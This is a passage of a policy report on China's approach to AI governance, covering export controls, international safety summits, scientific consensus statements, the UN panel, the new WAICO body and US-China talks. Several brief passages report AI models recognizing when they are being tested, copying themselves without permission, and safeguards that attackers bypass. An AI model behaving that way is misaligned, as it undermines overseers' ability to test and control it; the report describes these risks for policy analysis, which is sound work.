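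Chinese legal experts at a roundtable in May had already suggested how such limits might work for open-source AI. According to a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal, they proposed simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or not release them to the public.

Later in July, Xi praised openness at WAIC, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, apparently without close official scrutiny, as ChinaTalk noted. But Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a July 21 Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls.

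On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. They would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require licences for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, Xinhua reported. The treatment of models depends heavily on how they reach foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the October draft |
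|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology already published | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of controlled technology | Licence, almost automatic |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with a simplified process available |
| Restricted model installed locally elsewhere abroad | Licence |

For open models, this is far milder than what the legal experts proposed in May. It is also a strange way to prevent misuse, because a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but could publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals, with a licence that is granted almost automatically. Much will depend on how officials classify a general model that can both find vulnerabilities and write malicious code.

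The consultation closed on November 15, and the final catalogue was apparently still pending in early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. Registration is not a safety approval. The main items a company must supply, according to the ministries' announcement, are the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. They don't include results of dangerous-capability tests.

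### Safety, security or commercial advantage?

The commerce ministry gave both safety and security reasons for the controls. Its spokesman said that non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits the security concern. The draft imposes no tests for accidents or runaway AI, so fear of either explains much less of it.

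National security explains more. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. The draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data and from agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). ChinaTalk's Jordan thinks the gains from giving away powerful models are spread thinly across the government, while the harms fall on security agencies that don't want others to have the same hacking tools.

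Officials also wanted to protect a technological lead. The same draft covers solar panel manufacturing, which has nothing to do with AI misuse, and analysts quoted in Global Times spoke of preventing an outflow of core technologies. In a Q&A published by CCTV News, the spokesman promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced. This makes obvious sense for protecting a lead and some sense for safety, since controlling a dangerous technology achieves little once everyone has it, although older technology can still be dangerous.

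The most likely motive is therefore a mix of national security and technological advantage, with misuse a real concern for a few of the listed technologies. Concern for growth seems to have shaped the exemptions. The ministry consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and the routes it left open are the ones those companies use most to win customers abroad. After DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, the account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue commercializing "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

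## AI safety summits and scientific networks

Once a company publishes a model's weights, people in every country can use them, so no government can deal with the risks alone. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI at four international summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. China sent officials to all four and signed the main declaration at three of them, but it did not join other governments' agreements to work together on testing models. Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government and signed warnings about human extinction.

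### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite fierce opposition. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and said countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI", NDTV reported. The delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

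China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety. China has not signed a stronger statement on catastrophic risk at any later summit.

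Much of the declaration suited Chinese officials. Each country could classify risks by its own circumstances and laws, and the signatories welcomed "development-orientated" policies to help poorer countries build up their AI. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities, but did not require anyone to test models or report results.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments agreed that companies should no longer be the only judges of their models' safety, and hoped to share test results with other countries where relevant, according to a UK government press release. China wasn't in the group. The hosts of the first two summits invited it only to the ministerial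 meetings, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, so its absence doesn't show that it refused to join.

The same thing happened in May 2024, when national leaders met online for the first day of the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) and a statement of intent on cooperation between safety institutes.

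China did attend the ministers' meeting the next day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists 19 governments among the main participants but does not name China's delegate. China was the only one of the 19 that did not adopt the ministers' statement. Support for the statement extended beyond Western democracies to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

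In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), the ministers recognized their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries. They planned to determine when a risk becomes severe, and gave the examples of a model helping someone make biological weapons or copying itself without permission. Their safety institutes would share test data "as appropriate" and write testing guidelines together.

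These plans were modest and non-binding, and they would not have required China to admit foreign inspectors. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China was present but not part of the agreement, and gives no reason. China had no safety institute at the time, but neither did India, and the ministers' wording allowed countries to work through "other relevant institutions". Among Chinese companies, Tencent attended the ministers' sessions, and Zhipu signed the separate company commitments.

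### From catastrophe to economic opportunity

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda of the Seoul summit. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what made the Bletchley summit distinctive. France then made safety one of five topics for the Paris summit of February 2025.

A few weeks before Paris, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He wanted countries to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns about superintelligence. The memo is useful for tracing statements but collects only encouraging ones.

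China sent a more senior delegation to Paris than to Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led it as Xi's special envoy, but the delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several side events. China signed the final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, citing excessive regulation among other reasons, Lokmat Times reported. The newspaper also quoted a Chinese envoy who spoke of a non-discriminatory environment for AI development that would benefit all countries. This was close to what Wu had asked for at Bletchley.

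US vice president JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and criticized European technology regulation. This shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. Some thought the split might bring China and Europe closer, but most doubted it. Many noticed that the summit had turned from safety towards development and innovation. Some expected the safety debate to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that existential risks were imminent or already happening.

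The change suited Chinese officials who wanted to talk about growth and access to technology, but it was awkward for the scientists who launched CnAISDA beside the summit. They shared the concerns raised at Bletchley, while other countries were moving on to different ones. In their founding text, they wrote that they wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". According to Singer and colleagues, neither France nor India discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when announcing their institutes.

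By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, those concerns had disappeared from the main text. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) never uses the words "risk" or "safety". In a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, governments recognize the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. Elsewhere they "take note" of several voluntary schemes, such as a platform for copying successful uses of AI. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) pointed out that the text contained no concrete commitments. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration. The ministry now lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers.

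Chen Jiachang, another vice minister of science and technology, represented China. According to I-AIIG (2026), Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University, he presented Xi's 2023 diplomatic statement, the Global AI Governance Initiative, and called on countries to carry out a UN resolution on helping others build AI capacity. Chen said AI brought risks as well as opportunities, but the institute's summary includes no proposal for dealing with dangerous models. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) emphasized a "multi-polar" approach to governance and developing countries' wish to control their own data and computing power.

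Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, joined several rounds of consultations before the summit and made detailed recommendations on the final documents. He worked in the group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, which dealt largely with AI's use of energy and other resources. His colleague Wang Jingyu went to a side event on frontier AI safety. Chinese attendance at the summit itself may have been very low. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said that Chinese participation "was almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

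### The network of safety institutes

The institutes that had agreed in Seoul to cooperate held their first meeting as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

DigiChina gives three possible reasons for China's absence. Chinese officials may have been slow to set up an institute, the organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation, because France was a founding member and did not announce its institute until January 2025. Individual experts from Chinese institutions did join some of the San Francisco meetings.

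According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris believed Washington had built the network to standardize model testing within the West and create a de facto regulatory system that excluded China. This overstates the network's power, since it can't regulate anyone, and its members include Kenya and Singapore, which are not Western countries. But a shared test can gradually become a condition for selling a product, so a country that had no part in designing it would have reason to worry. Some Chinese experts feared that their government would respond by setting up rival standards.

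In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. They compare ways of testing advanced models and run joint exercises. CnAISDA gives China a body that could take part, but the members don't have to admit it. DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese participation to continue, especially after DeepSeek's success increased the sense of competition.

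The main known example of testing with a Chinese body is Singapore's work with BAAI, the Beijing laboratory that belongs to CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues report that the two collaborated on red teaming, but this involved only one laboratory and was not a joint test by China and the network. Working with BAAI would be harder for an American institute because BAAI is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Britain's institute has also approached Chinese organizations, but when it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it worked with the American testing body and no Chinese organization took part.

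### What Chinese scientists have signed

The scientific channels have been more open. At Bletchley, the countries represented agreed to support an independent report on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Chinese contributors included Zeng Yi, who sat on the expert advisory panel; Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a senior adviser; and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, one of the writers. The report gives governments shared evidence but does not tell them what to do, and its advisers don't necessarily agree with every finding.

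Some Chinese scientists, including Zeng, made a starker claim in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposal, so people with very different ideas about regulation could sign it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helped found, have produced more specific demands. In their first letter, in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice in September 2024, they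 called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. Xue Lan signed two of these three statements.

In an online discussion with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue complained that the world's many regional and bilateral AI agreements were too fragmented to be effective. Neither said his government would accept limits on Chinese laboratories.

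Singapore's government organizes the broadest of these channels. It held scientific exchanges in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a "Singapore Consensus" on research priorities. The 2025 version covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

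More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Five of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors include employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, but none of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Z.ai.

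They write that models can now undermine human control in ways that make safety testing much harder, for example by recognizing when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to understand their own safety systems. AI has already surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks for biological and chemical misuse, and developers are releasing such models with safeguards that attackers can consistently bypass.

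The passages on open-weight models are more uncomfortable for China, whose companies publish many of the best ones. The contributors link powerful open models to many cases of misuse and treat them as a shared international problem. They think developers should test what someone could do by retraining a model for harm before publishing it. They add that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

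The contributors took part as individuals, so Alibaba and Huawei have not promised to do any of this. They include two people from CAICT, an institute under China's industry ministry, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Chinese and foreign testers can therefore work on a common research agenda even though China doesn't belong to the safety institutes' network. None of the contributors are from CAISI, the US testing body.

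### Principles and duties

The table compares China's record with that of the United States. It includes a separate summit on military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024.

| Agreement | Main content | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Recognizes possible catastrophic harm; supports shared research | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Governments help with outside testing of models | Not in the group | Joined |
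| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent, 2024 | Safety institutes cooperate | Not in the group | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Outside evaluations, risk thresholds, shared testing guidelines | Attended, did not adopt | Adopted |
| Military AI blueprint, 2024 | Humans make the key decisions on nuclear weapons | Declined | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined |
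| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Voluntary schemes for growth and access | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China has signed general principles more readily than practical plans for testing. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because China apparently was not invited to two of the three sessions on testing. The ministers' meeting in Seoul is the only one where China was present while others agreed to work together on tests.

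The military summit doesn't fit the pattern. Nearly 100 countries took part, and their non-binding blueprint called for humans, not AI, to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China declined to sign that too. Two months later, Xi publicly agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. He may have preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington, or objected to another part of the blueprint, which also covered risk assessment and human oversight for military AI in general. India and Israel also attended without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

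The American record depends heavily on who is president. Under Joe Biden, the United States joined every agreement in the table that dealt with testing. Under Donald Trump, it rejected the Paris statement, which required no tests, and then endorsed the even looser text in New Delhi. The American institute has been renamed but has kept testing models, so the refusal in Paris didn't mean the United States had given up testing.

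None of the agreements requires a government to test a particular model, report a dangerous result or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory, so China has not refused such duties at these summits and the United States has not accepted them. Chinese developers already have to submit public chatbots to their own regulator's content tests, so officials in Beijing don't object to compulsory testing as such. Sharing the results with foreign governments would be a much bigger step, and in China, only scientists have so far asked for anything close to it.

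## The United Nations and China's own AI organization

China has been much more active in forums where developing countries have most of the votes. It sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI in 2024, and in 2026 it founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In both settings, Chinese diplomats argue that AI should be an "international public good" and that all countries have an equal right to develop it.

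### The growth formula abroad

When Chinese officials call AI a public good, they mean that every country should benefit from it. Economists use the term more strictly, for things like street lighting that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be shut out of. Premier Li Qiang told WAIC in July 2025 that humans should control AI and develop it for everyone as an "international public product", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. In the same speech, Li called AI a "new growth engine" and asked for a global framework that balances innovation and safety.

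The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian bloc that includes China, Russia and India, has adopted wording very close to China's domestic formula. Its leaders promised to "consistently uphold a balance between development and security" in international AI regulation, in a declaration quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

Open-weight models come closest to being what economists call a public good, because another copy costs almost nothing. Most poor countries lack chips, electricity and trained engineers, which are not public goods. Public goods also earn little for their suppliers, a point that Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, applies to Chinese AI in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European think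 tank CEIAS. China's offer therefore depends on companies, investors or the state continuing to pay for it. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would also block foreign access to some AI technology.

The right to develop AI is the diplomatic version of another domestic idea, that falling behind is itself a danger. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks China's new organization treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. This makes some sense, since a country without AI specialists can't check the models it imports or defend itself well against AI-enabled cyberattacks. But distributing capabilities does nothing about risks that grow with capability. If twenty more countries had models that could help someone make a pathogen, the world would be more dangerous, even though access would be fairer.

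China itself would benefit from such a right. The law professor Henry Gao, quoted in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, says China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage. If most governments agreed that every country had a right to develop AI, Washington would find its chip export controls harder to defend.

### Three texts on development and safety

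Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, and China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan a year later.

| Text | On development | On safety |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; no exclusive groups or coercive measures that hold other countries back | Testing and management according to risk; AI always under human control |
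| UN resolution, July 2024 | Help for developing countries with skills and infrastructure; an open, non-discriminatory business environment | General support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Computing power, networks, data and open-source software, with help for developing countries | Risk testing, shared information about threats, emergency response, research on making models easier to interpret |

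The initiative consisted mostly of principles. Besides equal rights, China wanted companies to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell AI to. Its safety proposals were fairly specific for 2023 and resembled what Chinese regulators were starting to do at home, but China didn't specify who would run the tests or what should happen after a bad result.

The resolution has the widest support of the three, because the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, with American backing. It covers only civilian AI and, like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, is not binding. Basu (2026) notes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that it links AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia now chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which holds seminars and other events. Its eighty members are countries and UN bodies.

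Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, describes the Action Plan as turning the initiative's principles into concrete steps. The plan's opening passage, in a translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), pairs "unprecedented opportunities for development" with unprecedented risks. But most of its thirteen points are about spreading AI, and most of its safety proposals come under one point. These proposals repeat what Xi had asked of the Politburo three months earlier, which was monitoring and emergency response. Information about threats would be the most useful thing for governments to share, and the ministers in Seoul had also wanted their institutes to share test data. But the Shanghai conference issued the Action Plan in its own name, so no government is responsible for carrying it out.

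### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Action Plan, China called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI. A month later, on August 26, 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarize the evidence without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others exchange views.

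No country may have more than two members on the UN's AI panel. China's are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against it. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in that September shows it is willing to discuss loss of control, but the panel has no power to demand information from OpenAI, DeepSeek or any other developer.

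China strongly supported global governance when countries discussed the Dialogue at the United Nations, and said every country should be included, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Only the United States objected, with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The first full session, held in Geneva in July 2026, was meant to produce a summary of the discussion rather than an agreement. China could therefore support the Dialogue without accepting new limits on its own laboratories, and the American refusal made that support look generous.

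### How WAICO came about

Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization on July 26, 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. Xi promoted it that November at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. AI Safety in China described the details as still sparse at the time. Officials said in June 2026, at a press conference on a white paper about global governance, that they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

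Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China on July 16, 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance gave WAICO some prestige, but it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

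Eight more states signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC is a project that tracks Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
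|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
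| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, without naming the newest. According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the first 37 account for nearly half of the world's land and population. But China and Russia make up much of that land and population.

Only five of the 19 countries in the G20 are on the list: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and South Korea are missing, as are Saudi Arabia and Mexico. India sent officials to the conference but didn't join. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, attributes this to poor relations with Beijing and worry about Chinese influence over critical technology. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*,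 says she won't believe WAICO is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins.

Signing a treaty usually expresses an intention to join, and ratification makes the commitment binding. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on November 6. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organization running. WAICO was therefore still being set up, even though many reports had described it as established since July.

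### What WAICO can do

Under the agreement, any state may become a member. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers, including non-member states, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC reported in August that the leadership wasn't settled yet.

WAICO has three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including through "AI+" projects suited to each country; and supporting the United Nations. The matching service takes its "AI+" label from AI Plus and carries that programme's aims abroad.

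RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more technical functions: harmonizing standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. The foreign ministry says members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC adds that members want to reduce risks and promote trustworthy AI. But none of these accounts of the agreement mentions a power to test a model, inspect a laboratory, set a binding limit or require a government to report an accident. WAICO appears to have no more authority over a dangerous model than the summits did.

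The organization could still take on safety work later. The Council could set up a working group on testing, and members could agree on safety standards. But if they adopted China's main standard for generative AI, they would mostly be testing for forbidden content.

WAICO has no public budget, and CEIAS found in August that little was known about its funding. Shanghai is an obvious potential funder, since an organization of this kind brings its host city conferences and contracts. But heavy dependence on its host would weaken WAICO's claim to be independent.

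### Five thousand training places

Xi made his most concrete promises in his speech at the 2026 conference. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will also work with six regional groups to set up centres for applying AI. The groups cover Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the BRICS countries. CEIAS also mentions a plan to deploy an AI system that warns of bad weather.

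The training promise comes to 1,000 places a year. If China gave them all to the other 36 countries on SESEC's list, each would get about 28 a year, although the offer is also open to other developing countries. That won't create an AI industry anywhere, but the training could still matter if the places go to the few officials who write a country's AI rules or choose its suppliers. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's collection that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting standards and building networks, which gradually shape what governments accept as good practice.

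Some of this work predates WAICO. China has had an AI centre for the BRICS countries in Shanghai since January 2025 and another with Laos. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly looks like a grouping of AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. If so, a good test of its value will be whether members get anything they couldn't have got from Beijing directly.

At the conference, the government also released a plan by the NDRC for cooperation on AI development and an initiative by the CAC on governing AI agents. The CAC initiative includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models", according to Johanna Costigan of DigiChina. The two agencies thus have roughly the same roles abroad as at home, with the NDRC responsible for growth and the CAC for control.

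### Does WAICO spread Chinese technology?

Critics think WAICO will help Chinese companies win customers and make their government's rules seem normal. Schaefer calls it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries onto Chinese AI chips, cloud services, models and software. Countries that build their public services on one supplier's technology find it hard to switch later.

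Basu worries about the politics built into Chinese language models, which might, for example, censor discussion of the right to protest wherever a customer uses them. People who have the weights can train some of this out, as they can safety refusals, but a ministry with few engineers probably won't. Basu also expects China to use WAICO to build common positions among its members and then take those positions to the United Nations, where every member state has one vote in the General Assembly.

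Chinese models were spreading quickly before WAICO existed. In the last week of June 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used Chinese models 78 percent more than American ones, according to India's World. OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole world market. The models were winning customers because they were cheap and good enough. WAICO might also help them spread through government contracts and common standards, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of low prices.

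WAICO's members haven't necessarily accepted China's ideas about governance. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries hadn't backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Dozens signed up for WAICO within three months, so he underestimated their interest. He may still be right that most developing countries want to work with several powers at once. Kenya, for example, belongs both to WAICO and to the international network of AI safety institutes.

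### Who was left out first?

Caster considers WAICO a parallel institution, built to help Beijing's approach compete with one based on human rights. He notes that China doesn't need it to replace existing forums, because its members can promote Chinese positions there too. With several rival bodies, governments can choose the least demanding one. If each body wrote its own safety standards, a developer could pick the weakest and still call its model certified.

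China's defenders reply that governance was already split. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese institute's contrast between WAICO, which is open to every state, and an American approach based on export controls and small exclusive groups. The network of safety institutes had only one African founder, Kenya. Costigan thinks China's promise to protect countries from exclusion will matter to the many that have no frontier laboratory. Those countries saw how quickly they could lose access in June 2026, when the US government briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

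The reply describes the testing groups fairly but the summits less well. About 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, more than twice as many as have signed up to WAICO. Developing countries also attended the Bletchley summit, though they had less influence over the agenda than the hosts did.

China also chose to create WAICO outside the United Nations, which it calls the main channel. It could have put the same money and training places into a UN programme, although the United States might then have obstructed that programme. WAICO's promise to support the UN makes a split less likely, but the two organizations could still diverge if members start to settle questions at WAICO before the UN considers them.

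WAICO also doesn't yet offer joint work on test methods, which the smaller groups limited to their members. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging rigorous testing, because some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones and more countries are starting to use them. Until it does, a health ministry in Zambia that wants to check a Chinese model's safety will have to test it alone, trust the developer or look for an outside assessment.

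## Talks with the United States

China is the only WAICO member with a leading frontier laboratory. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so an agreement that effectively limited them would need both the United States and China. The two governments have held formal talks on AI since 2024. They have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to continue a dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Nothing they have published requires either government to test, restrict or delay a model.

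### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which included export controls, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

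In November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so it is much better documented than most of what followed. Both also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted AI to launch missiles and the promise didn't affect any company's products or China's access to chips.

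### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing for a summit in May 2026. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, counts an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails" among the summit's few concrete results. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, is more critical, noting that nobody signed anything and that the AI chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't reaching it in September. Both descriptions are fair if the leaders promised to cooperate without settling how.

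The next talks took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led them as part of an eighth round of trade negotiations, CCTV News reported. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, but outside that mechanism. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents related to national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

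The leaders confirmed the plan at their summit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both the Chinese and American versions. They are almost the same, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. However, the White House promised the next exchange "by" November rather than in November, and used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout.

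The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese officials still wrote "artificial intelligence" in the text that recorded the agreement. The difference in wording matters little in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one side reports an agreement.

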